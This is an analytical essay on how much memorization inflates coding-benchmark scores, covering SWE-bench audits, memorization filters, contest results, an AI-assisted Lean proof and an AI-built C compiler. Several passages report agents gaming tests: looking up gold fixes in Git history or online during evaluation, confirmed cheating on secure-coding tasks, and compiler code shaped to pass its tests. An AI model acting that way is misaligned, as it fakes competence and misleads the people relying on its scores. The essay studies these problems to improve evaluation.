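In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and the text of an issue, without any code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. In a second test, they deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that also appeared in the original.

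| Source of the issues | Models that named a correct file | Highest overlap with the original function |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% of the time | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50–68% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular projects | up to 53% | 13.9% |

Much of the success at naming files could come from ordinary familiarity with a project. Programmers who know Django, a framework for building websites and one of the 12 projects, might guess that a complaint about username validation concerns a file called `validators.py`. About 27% of the Verified issues also reveal the location. But when Liang and colleagues excluded such issues, models still did best on Verified and worse on other projects.

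The researchers attribute the decline from Verified to the other SWE-bench tasks to recall of specific tasks. But reviewers had chosen the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which also make the file easier to name. The gap between the 12 projects and the seven others is larger, but project size could also explain it, because a file is harder to name in a bigger project. The researchers' comparison of project sizes covers other test sets, not these seven projects.

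The overlap results are harder to explain by familiarity with a project, because overlap was much lower for newer issues from the same projects. But a bug fix usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so a model could score well by remembering the project's code without remembering the fix.

In a third test, models received the lines just before each change and had to write what came next. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Many of these passages are very short. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) counts 161 Verified tasks whose fix changes only one or two lines, which a good programmer might write without having seen them. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on Verified, so there is no measured rate of lucky guesses to subtract from these figures.

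### What OpenAI's probing recovered

For every SWE-bench Verified task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to get the same details from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash or a chat version of GPT-5.2. GPT-5 could change tactics and supply the opening words of an answer. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the questioned model produced, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

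For some tasks, all three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the task description. OpenAI published one example from each model, and some of the examples are stronger evidence of recall than others.

Gemini 3 Flash received only a Django task's ID and a request for the task's text and patch. It described the bug, in which Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. It also gave the correct fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two regular expressions, and the right line numbers. The ID contains none of these details, so the model must have recalled them.

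GPT-5.2 received an ID and most of an issue's title, which concerned an unnecessary database query when a username is missing. It supplied the two lines that the gold patch adds, including a check for a missing password that the prompt had not mentioned. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before, rather than after, a step that looks for the username under another label, such as an email address. As a result, some valid logins would fail.

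Claude Opus 4.5 quoted six lines from Astropy, an astronomy library, including a two-line comment. The patch deletes these lines, and the prompt had already described the behavior that the patch was meant to stop. Opus had clearly memorized part of Astropy, but a model can read that code in the repository during the real test.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks it recovered from each model, so the probing shows contamination but does not measure how much it raises scores. Fifteen turns of prompting for recall also make recall easier than it is in a normal run, which includes no such prompts.

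GPT-5.2's work on another Django task is better evidence that recall helps during an actual attempt. The hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. In its reasoning, the model noted that Django had perhaps added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Knowledge of later releases is useful in ordinary Django work, but here it is part of the answer, because the test uses a version of the project from before the parameter was added.

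### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problems they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

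In 49 of these, the tests require implementation details that the issue leaves open. One example comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for the tool to read type annotations, but the tests import a new function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behavior that the description omits. For example, a pull request for SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three faults in a function that finds modular roots. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

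OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, instead.

### Anthropic's memorization filter

Six weeks later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9% on Verified, compared with 80.8% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model argues that memorization does not explain the improvement.

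To test this, the company had a Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory. The model looked for signs such as a distinctive comment, or code copied word for word where other approaches would have worked. The company told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler check searched for long matches in comments.

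Anthropic then removed suspicious problems and scored the models on the rest. If any model's attempt at a problem exceeded the threshold, Anthropic removed that problem for every model. It repeated the calculation across the full range of thresholds. Its reference threshold of 0.7 removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench versions. Removing them narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. On Verified, Mythos Preview kept at least 9.6 points of its original 13.1-point lead.

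The auditor found signs of recall in all three versions. In one case, Mythos Preview built and tested its own solution, then appeared to remember the gold patch and finished with the same helper functions as the patch. It could evidently solve the problem without recall, so removing such a case from its score would understate its ability.

However, as the filter loosened and let suspicious problems back in, the scores of Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about level. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder problems, which the older models could not solve on their own.

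### Recall that the filter could miss

The auditor is given only the finished patch, and a model can use a remembered fix without copying its text. For example, the tested model might recall that the tests need `edit_only` and write everything else itself. In the study of functional memorization by Meeus and colleagues, text comparison missed most cases, and a language model caught more but not all. Anthropic's auditor is also a language model, so it probably does better than text comparison, but the company does not report how many known cases of recall it catches.

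The pseudonymous programmer kmdupr33 published a simulation of the threshold test in *anthropic-error*. It creates 500 problems, and an older model solves about 80% of them. A newer model solves all of those and about half of the rest. Each extra solution raises that problem's memorization score, so the newer model improves only on problems where its answers look more like recall.

Even so, the newer model's lead shrinks only slightly as the filter tightens. The probabilities in the code imply an average lead of 10 points with all problems included, 9.4 points at a threshold of 0.7 and 9.0 points at 0.3.

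This result comes largely from a difference between the simulation and Anthropic's method. kmdupr33 filters each model by its own scores, so dropping the newer model's suspicious solutions from its total leaves many of the same problems in the older model's total as failures. Anthropic removed each suspicious problem for both models. If the simulation did the same, the lead would shrink to about 4.5 points at 0.7 and 0.9 points at 0.3. The published code is therefore weak evidence against Anthropic's chart.

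The simulated detector detects recall to some extent, because it gives every extra solution a higher score. If it detected none, the newer model would keep its 10-point lead at every threshold under either method. A stable lead could therefore mean that recall played little part, or that the auditor failed to detect it. Telling these explanations apart requires tests whose answers the model cannot have seen.

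### Evidence from other tests

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks that appear in no training data. Such gains would be evidence of generalization, but the company's discussion of contamination gives no scores for these benchmarks. Outsiders had little chance to check the claim because Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners.

Its successor is easier to compare. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models includes results from other coding tests:

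- FrontierCode uses tasks from real pull requests, with project maintainers writing the descriptions and grading criteria.
- CursorBench uses tasks from the staff and users of Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Cursor ran the test itself.

*Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports results from another benchmark. Its "tasteful" score includes design preferences and a judge's view of the code's quality, which its basic score leaves out.

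| Test | Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 80.0% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| FrontierCode, main set | 48.8% | 37.3% | 28.2% |
| CursorBench | 72.9% | – | 64.3% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic | 46.5% | 39.8% | 56.8% |
| Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful | 29.1% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

Fable 5 beats the older Opus 4.8 on every test with scores for both, so its improvement is not limited to SWE-bench. This makes it less likely that recall explains most of the improvement in the Claude models. FrontierCode is only limited evidence against recall, because its tasks also come from public projects. CursorBench uses work that is less likely to be in training data, but it compares Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, not with Opus 4.8.

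The comparison with GPT-5.5 depends much more on the test. Fable 5 leads by 21 points on SWE-Bench Pro and by 9 on CursorBench, but trails by 10 on the basic version of Senior SWE-Bench. Differences in the amount of recall and in what each test rewards could both contribute to this.

Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified and Fable 5 scored 95%, but Anthropic has not published another threshold sweep with these scores. For memorization screening, it refers readers to the work on Mythos Preview. A newer model could have memorized different problems, so the old sweep does not establish whether memorization affected the new scores.

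By September, the company had stopped reporting Verified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 81.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and mentions no memorization screening alongside the score. The model also scored 67.4% on DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination. Comparing the two scores can't show how much recall contributes, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Anthropic also found that DeepSWE's hidden tests sometimes reject valid solutions, so writing new tasks does not guarantee fair tests.

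### How models pass flawed tasks

The highest scores on Verified are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI described the 82 flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. At 93.9%, Mythos Preview failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks in an average run:

flawed tasks passed ≥ 82 − 30.5 ≈ 51

This is a minimum, reached only if every failure was on a flawed task. The same calculation for Mythos 5 gives a minimum of 59.

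Recall is an obvious explanation. A model that has memorized the pull request can reproduce the name that the tests import, or fix faults that the tests check but the issue doesn't mention. The `edit_only` example shows that this can happen.

A capable model might also guess what the tests require, which would be generalization rather than recall. In the Pylint task, the tests import `get_annotation` from a file that also provides the function `get_visibility`. A model that follows the project's naming habits could choose the right name without having seen the fix. In the SymPy task, a thorough model might notice and repair the related faults without being asked.

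Even if all of Mythos Preview's failures were among the 49 tasks with unstated implementation details, it must have passed at least 18 of them, so guessing still has many passes to explain. Some of those details may be easy to infer from the surrounding code, while others may be arbitrary.

The audit may also have been too strict. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of the 82 occasionally. Whether a competent programmer could infer a missing requirement is a matter of judgment, and an unfair task can still be solvable.

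The published evidence does not show how many of the 51 or more passes each explanation accounts for. Researchers could learn more by renaming `get_annotation` in the tests to something equally natural. A model that guesses from the project's habits should match the new name about as often as the old one, while a model that recalls the fix should keep writing the old one.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Deng and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder than Verified and less exposed to training data. The average gold patch changes 107 lines across four files. The 1,865 tasks form three sets:

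| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and results are public |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, for later checks on overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Tasks are private, results are public |

Deng and colleagues expect the open-source projects' copyleft licenses to deter companies from training on their code. This protection is weak because the code is still on the public web, and Xu and colleagues had already found models closely reproducing copyleft functions.

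When OpenAI ran its probing method on Pro, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination than on Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. The last result is limited evidence against memorization, because reciting 107 lines is much harder than reciting a two-line Django fix. In April 2026, Anthropic described Pro as having no public leakage of answers, even though its own auditor had found signs of memorization there. By June, Anthropic described the leakage only as "reduced".

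An experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests that recall contributed little to the models' original scores. Each task description includes requirements and, where needed, the names that the tests expect. When the researchers removed these details, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. A model that remembered the gold patches would not have needed the names, so most of the original successes probably depended on those details, at least for these 2025 models.

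The same models did worse on private code. GPT-5 solved 15.7% of the commercial tasks and Opus 4.1 solved 17.8%. Chance could explain Opus's 5-point drop but not GPT-5's 10-point drop. Recall of public code might explain part of the difference, but Deng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of navigating a company's codebase. The held-out set would make a better comparison because it mirrors the public one, but they published no scores for it.

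The public scores in that comparison come from runs with a spending limit of $2 per task. The commercial runs probably had the same limit, since all six models in the commercial results also appear in the public results with the limit, while only two appear in the main public results. GPT-5 scored 41.8% in the main public run. Comparing that with the commercial score of 15.7% would make the gap look more than twice as large, but much of that gap would probably be due to the spending limit.

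The $2 limit also affects how fast progress appears to be. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a rise on the public set from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score at medium reasoning under the $2 limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the main run by Deng and colleagues, scored 43.6%. Measured from that score, the rise to 80.3% (the score of Mythos 5) is about 37 points instead of 57. That is still very fast, but more than a third of the apparent gain comes from the choice of starting point.

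The software around a model also affects its score. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares models in a plain command-line setup with the same models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in the plain setup and 54.7% in Codex, while GPT-5.4 nano, its smallest version, scored 37.4% and 52.1%. Spending limits and agent software can each change a model's score by more than many estimates of the effect of recall, even though neither changes what the model memorized.

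OpenAI later found many flawed tasks in SWE-bench Pro too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. After agents that could run the code examined the flagged tasks, a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five software engineers checked each flagged task, and the total was 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use it.

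In one task, the instructions specify a single space at the start of a line but the tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions will fail. Other tasks have tests so incomplete that an unfinished fix can pass. The engineers considered incomplete tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69.

Mythos 5 failed an average of about 144 Pro tasks, so it passed at least 105 of the tasks the engineers counted as broken. But 69 of the broken tasks had weak tests, which could have let it pass them. It passed at least 36 of the other 180, which had tests that were too strict or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading. As on Verified, recall could explain some of these passes, but so could good guesses or mistakes in the audit.

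### Finding the answer during the test

An agent can also find the fix during the test. Some versions of SWE-Bench Pro give the agent a repository that has been reset to its old state but still contains its later history, so the agent can read the fix using Git, the program that tracks changes to code. An agent with internet access can also download a corrected version of the project. CAIS collected records of agents doing both.

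A model with no memory of the project could do this, so it is not recall. Neither are the look-ups that the Qwen Team saw during reinforcement learning.

CAIS hid the original history, gave the agent a new repository with a single starting version, and blocked access to GitHub. With these changes and Codex as the agent, GPT-5.4 scored 3.0 points below the figure OpenAI reported, and two smaller versions scored 3.7 and 0.3 points below theirs. Look-ups in OpenAI's runs might explain these differences, but OpenAI may already have blocked them, in which case other parts of the setup could be the cause. CAIS warns that stronger models may find other ways around the restrictions.

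Look-ups are easier to prevent than recall, and easier to detect because they leave commands in the agent's log. The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 secure-coding tasks and confirmed cheating on 38 of them. It attributes almost all of these cases to fixes the model had memorized from the original projects, and notes that no prompt instruction can prevent this.

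## Private code and problems with no published solution

For some tasks, no solution was available to train on because a company had kept the code private, contest organizers had only just written the problem, or nobody had ever solved it. A model that succeeds at such a task cannot have recalled the whole answer.

A model that solves a problem with no published solution may still have recalled the parts of its answer. Suppose a contest problem asks for the heaviest truck that can cross a region in under an hour, over bridges with different weight limits. One solution is to guess a weight, run a textbook shortest-route algorithm on the bridges that can bear it, and use binary search to raise or lower the guess. Algorithms courses teach both methods, and competitive programmers call the combination "binary search on the answer". A model that solves the truck problem this way has invented neither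 method, but it has still generalized because it had to recognize that they fit the problem.

### Code that a company never published

*Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data* (Ahmed, Bird and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models do worse on code they cannot have seen by comparing two OpenAI models' performance on open-source code and on Microsoft's private code. The private functions came from developer tools, online services, desktop software and internal infrastructure, and the researchers checked by hand that none of the code was public. The open-source functions came from the 10,000 most popular GitHub projects in each of C# and C++, so the models had probably trained on many of them. The table shows the results for the stronger model, Code-Davinci-002.

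| Task | C#, open source | C#, private | C++, open source | C++, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token correct | 71.3% | 71.6% | 71.9% | 64.4% |
| Next line exactly right | 24.5% | 25.1% | 33.5% | 21.6% |
| Whole function from a description (similarity score out of 100) | 29.9 | 23.6 | 16.9 | 13.3 |

The model completed Microsoft's private C# code just as well as open-source C# code. Recall of particular files therefore seems to have added little to its C# scores, unless the private code was easier to complete.

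Ahmed and colleagues summarize the C# results as showing little difference, but in the last row the score for private code was 6 points lower. That row covers writing a whole function, which is closer to what programmers now ask of a model. The score measures how much the output resembles the original function, not whether it works. Recalling the original would raise the score, but so would knowing how open-source programmers usually write.

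The C++ results are harder to interpret. The abstract attributes the drop to identifiers, on which next-token accuracy fell from 59.0% to 46.2%. But accuracy on all other tokens also fell, from 79.8% to 73.9%, and by the study's counts identifiers account for only slightly more than half of the drop. Microsoft's private C++ also differed from public C++ in style. Its identifiers were longer, and an embedding model placed the two kinds of C++ much further apart than the two kinds of C#. The model may have done worse because it lost the benefit of recall, or because it generalized poorly to an unfamiliar style.

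GPT-3.5-Turbo's next-token accuracy was only 4 points lower on private C++ than on public C++, while Code-Davinci-002's was 7.5 points lower. GPT-3.5-Turbo also completed about 15% of lines exactly in both. If private C++ were simply harder, both models should have lost about the same amount. Recall could explain why Code-Davinci-002, the specialized code model, lost more. But GPT-3.5-Turbo was weaker on every completion task, so its accuracy also had less room to fall.

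Both models are obsolete, and the study left out functions longer than 400 tokens. GPT-5, a newer model, did worse on the commercial tasks in SWE-Bench Pro than on the public ones, but this comparison has the same problem, because private code differs from public code in other ways besides being absent from training data.

### Problems written for a contest

The organizers of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) write new problems for its World Finals each year. At the 2025 finals, teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both ran systems on the same problems during the event.

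OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that it had the same PDF and the same five hours as the students, and sent its programs to an official judge. According to OpenAI, nobody adjusted the system for the contest. Willison (2025) learned from an OpenAI researcher that it could run code but had no internet access. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, all on the first try according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*. An experimental model solved the hardest one in nine attempts, according to The Decoder.

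Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think worked remotely and started 10 minutes after the students. It solved 10 problems, and its times for the separate problems add up to 677 minutes. Google DeepMind (2025) says this would have placed it second among the university teams. The best team solved 11, according to *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*.

New problems can still repeat old ones in different words, as Spiesberger and colleagues found for many CodeForces problems. Such repetition is a poor explanation for at least part of the scores in the finals, because Gemini solved a problem that no university team solved, and OpenAI's system must have solved it too. Finalists practice on large numbers of past problems, so some team would probably have recognized this one if it had been a reworded old problem.

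The clearest result from 2026 comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for high school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system built on a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The system ran during the event under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions that contestants had. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The best contestant scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12.

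A version of the same model had scored 502 on the 2025 problems, which were already public. If much of that score had come from recalling published solutions, the model should have scored lower on the new problems. It scored higher, even though the new problems seem to have been harder for people, since the gold threshold was 77 points lower in 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because the system changed between the two tests.

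Training and search both contributed. A smaller model in the same study scored 130 on the 2025 problems before its contest training, which drew on a collection of 22,000 problems, and 291 afterward. Its score rose to 468 with GenCorrect, a procedure that generates, evaluates and refines varied solutions. More than half of the improvement came from this search during the test. Even when submissions are limited, a system can write and discard any number of programs before submitting one, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a model's first program would be right.

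### Proofs that nobody had written

An open problem has no known solution that could leak into training data, whereas a contest problem has one that its author knows. The most famous example of an open problem is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

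A false proof can fool a reader, and a faulty program can pass a weak test, so the value of this example depends on the checking. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers verified the proof within a day:

1. They confirmed that the statement of the hypothesis was right. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
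2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Checking shows that a proof is correct, but a copied proof would pass too. The evidence against copying is that nobody had published a valid proof, though mathematicians had searched for one since 1859. People have circulated many mistaken proofs, but Lean would have rejected a faithful copy of any of them.

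The one unpublished rival was a proof attempt by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes Masullo's approach as distinct and his 940-page manuscript as far from ready by Masullo's own account. Even if Claude had somehow trained on the manuscript, it would have had no finished proof to copy.

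Claude worked on the proof with Alpöge. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began with a simpler case and steered the work toward a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a key suggestion near the end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore evidence of what a model can do when an expert chooses the direction, at least in the early stages.

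An earlier result involved much less expert guidance. In August, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised this figure to 67.2%. MindStudio, a software company, reports that the employee running the session was not a mathematician and mostly told the model to keep going. Claude started 60 sub-agents, which tried about 650 unsuccessful approaches before the model found one that worked. Anthropic says the result drew on decades of earlier research, so many of its parts were known methods, which Claude combined in an unpublished way after a long search.

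The August result probably wasn't a draft of the November proof. TechSpot quotes the mathematician James Maynard as saying there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the hypothesis itself.

It is too early to say how much of the November proof is new mathematics. Alpöge published no ordinary paper with it, and McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In March, Terence Tao said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. Such a connection would recombine existing ideas, though in an extraordinary way.

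The length of the proof doesn't show how original it is. Alpöge's code builds directly only on Mathlib, so it has to include proofs of anything else it needs, even results that mathematicians already knew. In September, Claude converted the published 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that the Lean version ran to 13 million lines. That code was three-quarters as long as the Riemann proof, even though its main argument came from people.

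For less famous problems, it is harder to be sure that no solution has been published. A problem may be on a list of open questions because the list's maintainer missed an old paper, and a model that solves it might be recalling that paper. TechSpot notes that AI companies have faced criticism when their systems reproduced existing mathematical work. Some results on lesser-known problems look new. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that ChatGPT proved a conjecture for a 23-year-old with no advanced training, using a method that no human had thought of.

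None of this gives a success rate. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October, but calculating a rate also requires the number of problems the models tried.

### A familiar kind of program

Most software resembles something that already exists, which makes recall much harder to rule out than for an open problem. A C compiler, which turns C programs into machine code, is an extreme case because the source code of two excellent ones, GCC and the LLVM-based Clang, has been public for many years.

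In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, who led the 2022 study of memorization and model size, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a new C compiler in Rust. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the agents worked on a shared codebase for two weeks, which cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini wrote none of the compiler's code and put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback that kept the agents on track.

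He calls the result a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. The term usually means that the team has never studied the original code. Cutting off the internet prevents the agents from looking things up, but it can't remove what a model learned in training.

*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) reviews the compiler's published code and history. Chris Lattner started both LLVM and Clang, so he was well placed to recognize borrowings. He finds "nothing novel" in the design, which resembles LLVM's and follows standard practice throughout. In his view, Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. He also notes that others found standard headers and utility code that strongly resembled existing versions. But he rejects the criticism that this makes the project illegitimate, since he learned from GCC when he built Clang.

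If Claude did translate whole components from memory, that would be functional memorization, which is a form of recall. Lattner's review supports this less firmly than his wording suggests, because it doesn't systematically compare the two codebases. Some of his examples are names such as `GetElementPtr` and `Mem2Reg`. A programmer who had never encountered LLVM would not choose them, but they appear in so many files and tutorials that, like `math.ceil`, they are evidence of general familiarity rather than of recall from one source. The C standard also specifies much of what a standard header contains, so some resemblance is unavoidable. Arbitrary choices that the new compiler shares with GCC or LLVM would be better evidence, provided neither the standard nor the tests require them.

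The failures suggest that Claude could not simply recite an existing compiler. One stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors needs 16-bit code that fits within 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that stage. Even with every optimization on, the programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC compiles with none. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had presumably trained on the same well-known compilers. The compiler it wrote passed large test suites but could not build any large real project. The newer model might have recalled more, but finding and fixing thousands of interacting faults in new Rust code also takes skill beyond remembering GCC's code.

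Lattner's more serious criticism was that some of the compiler's design choices seemed to serve its tests rather than solve the general problem. He concluded that the compiler would not work well far beyond those tests, and its list of reported bugs appeared to confirm this. Writing code to satisfy particular tests is a different weakness from recall, since such code can be entirely original. Opus 4.6 is also several releases old, so its limits are poor evidence about current models.

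The agents had a correct compiler, GCC, to compare against, which they would not have for a truly new kind of program. When all 16 got stuck on the same fault while compiling Linux, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler the rest. If the system then failed, the fault had to involve the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down. Having agents write a compiler for an invented language would remove that reference and leave them much less to recall. It would also extend the tests with rare programming languages, which used short programs, to a large project.

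Everyday coding falls between the compiler and the contests. The requests are often variations on familiar tasks, and they rarely come with a thorough test suite or a precise statement of what the program should do. Carlini chose his project to find the limit of what models could achieve, and one such project can't show how often a model would succeed at ordinary ones.

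## What recall means for judging competence and forecasting progress

A benchmark score combines tasks a model solved by recall with tasks it worked out. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model usually cares more about the tasks it worked out, because their own work is unlikely to be on the benchmark. Forecasters also need to know whether the share solved by recall is changing from one model to the next.

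### A simple formula for a score

Suppose a model can recall solutions to a share c of a benchmark's tasks and passes all of those. It solves a share g of the remaining tasks by generalization. Its score S is then:

S = c + (1 − c) × g

Solving for g gives the pass rate on tasks that the model cannot recall:

g = (S − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose a model scores 80% on a set of tasks and solves every task it can recall. If it can recall 10% of the tasks, its success rate on the rest is about 78%. If it can recall half of them, that rate is 60%.

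If a model can solve a share g of tasks without recall, and recall lets it solve a share c of the rest, its score exceeds g by c × (1 − g). Weak models fail more tasks without recall, so recall inflates their scores the most. When c is 20%, a model with a g of 20% scores 36%, while a model with a g of 90% scores 92%.

The inflation of a strong model's score is small in percentage points, but it can still hide a lot of failures:

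1 − S = (1 − c) × (1 − g)

If a model recalls the answers to half the tasks in a benchmark (c = 50%) and solves 96% of the unfamiliar ones (g = 96%), it scores 98%, only two points too high. But it fails on 4% of unfamiliar tasks, twice the 2% a reader would expect from the score, and that is a big difference to anyone who leaves an agent to work unsupervised.

The share c is usually smaller than the share of tasks with solutions in the training data, because a model often fails to use what it has seen. StarCoderBase had seen solutions to 20.8% of MBPP problems. Riddell and colleagues report that it scored 41.6% overall and 33.8% on the unseen problems, and the formula gives a c of only about 12% from those scores.

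The formula also assumes that the tasks a model can recall are otherwise no easier or harder than the rest. This is often false, since the most widely copied tasks tend to be standard exercises that a good model would solve anyway. If the model that scores 80% with half the tasks recalled could have solved 90% of those tasks without recall, it would have scored 75%, so recall added 5 points. If it could have solved only 20% of them, it would have scored 40%, so recall added 40 points. In both cases, g is 60%, but it describes only the tasks that the model could not recall.

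No correction for recall will reveal shallow generalization. A model trained on questions closely related to the test questions may have a high g on that benchmark and a lower one elsewhere.

Recall can distort comparisons between models. If two models can recall the same half of a benchmark, a 20-point difference in their solve rates on the other half appears as a 10-point difference in score. If they can recall different amounts, the model that solves a smaller share of the problems it can't recall may rank higher. For example, a model that recalls 30% of the problems and solves 60% of the rest scores 72%, which is higher than a model that recalls none and solves 70%.

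### When recall is part of competence

Some recall is programming skill, such as knowing `math.ceil`, the order of a library function's arguments or the standard algorithms. A benchmark score that includes this kind of recall is a fair guide to how a model will do on ordinary work with popular tools.

A benchmark that uses only well-known Python packages is a worse guide to how a model will perform with rare libraries. When Merullo and colleagues removed the components that a model needed for recitation, its accuracy fell much more on rare facts than on common ones. Such a benchmark therefore doesn't test the knowledge that a model is most likely to lack.

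Private conventions are harder still, because a model can follow more familiar ones instead. Suppose a company's own `round_up` function takes the step size first and the number second. A model that has seen the opposite order in thousands of public files may use that order even with the company's code in its prompt. Variants of well-known problems cause the same kind of error. In the tests by Song and colleagues, a minority of wrong answers reused the algorithm for the original problem. For a user with such tasks, a score on familiar problems overstates the model's reliability.

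Tests also check only part of what a programmer has to get right. METR's *Notes* summarize a March 2026 study which found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. This shortfall probably has little to do with recall. The gold patches are changes the projects accepted, so a model that copied them exactly should have done well with reviewers. If anything, the rejections suggest that many passing patches were not close copies, although reviewers might also reject some of the originals.

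### Are language models just retrieving?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that language models generalize the way their answers suggest. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he described what they do well as approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model rebuilds a plausible answer word by word from what it absorbed in training, so the answer can look new even when no reasoning produced it.

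His main evidence came from puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved some of them, but its performance collapsed when the researchers gave the objects and actions unrelated names. The renaming did not change the puzzles' logic, and ordinary planning software solved them as easily as before. He concluded that people should use language models to suggest answers and a separate program to check them.

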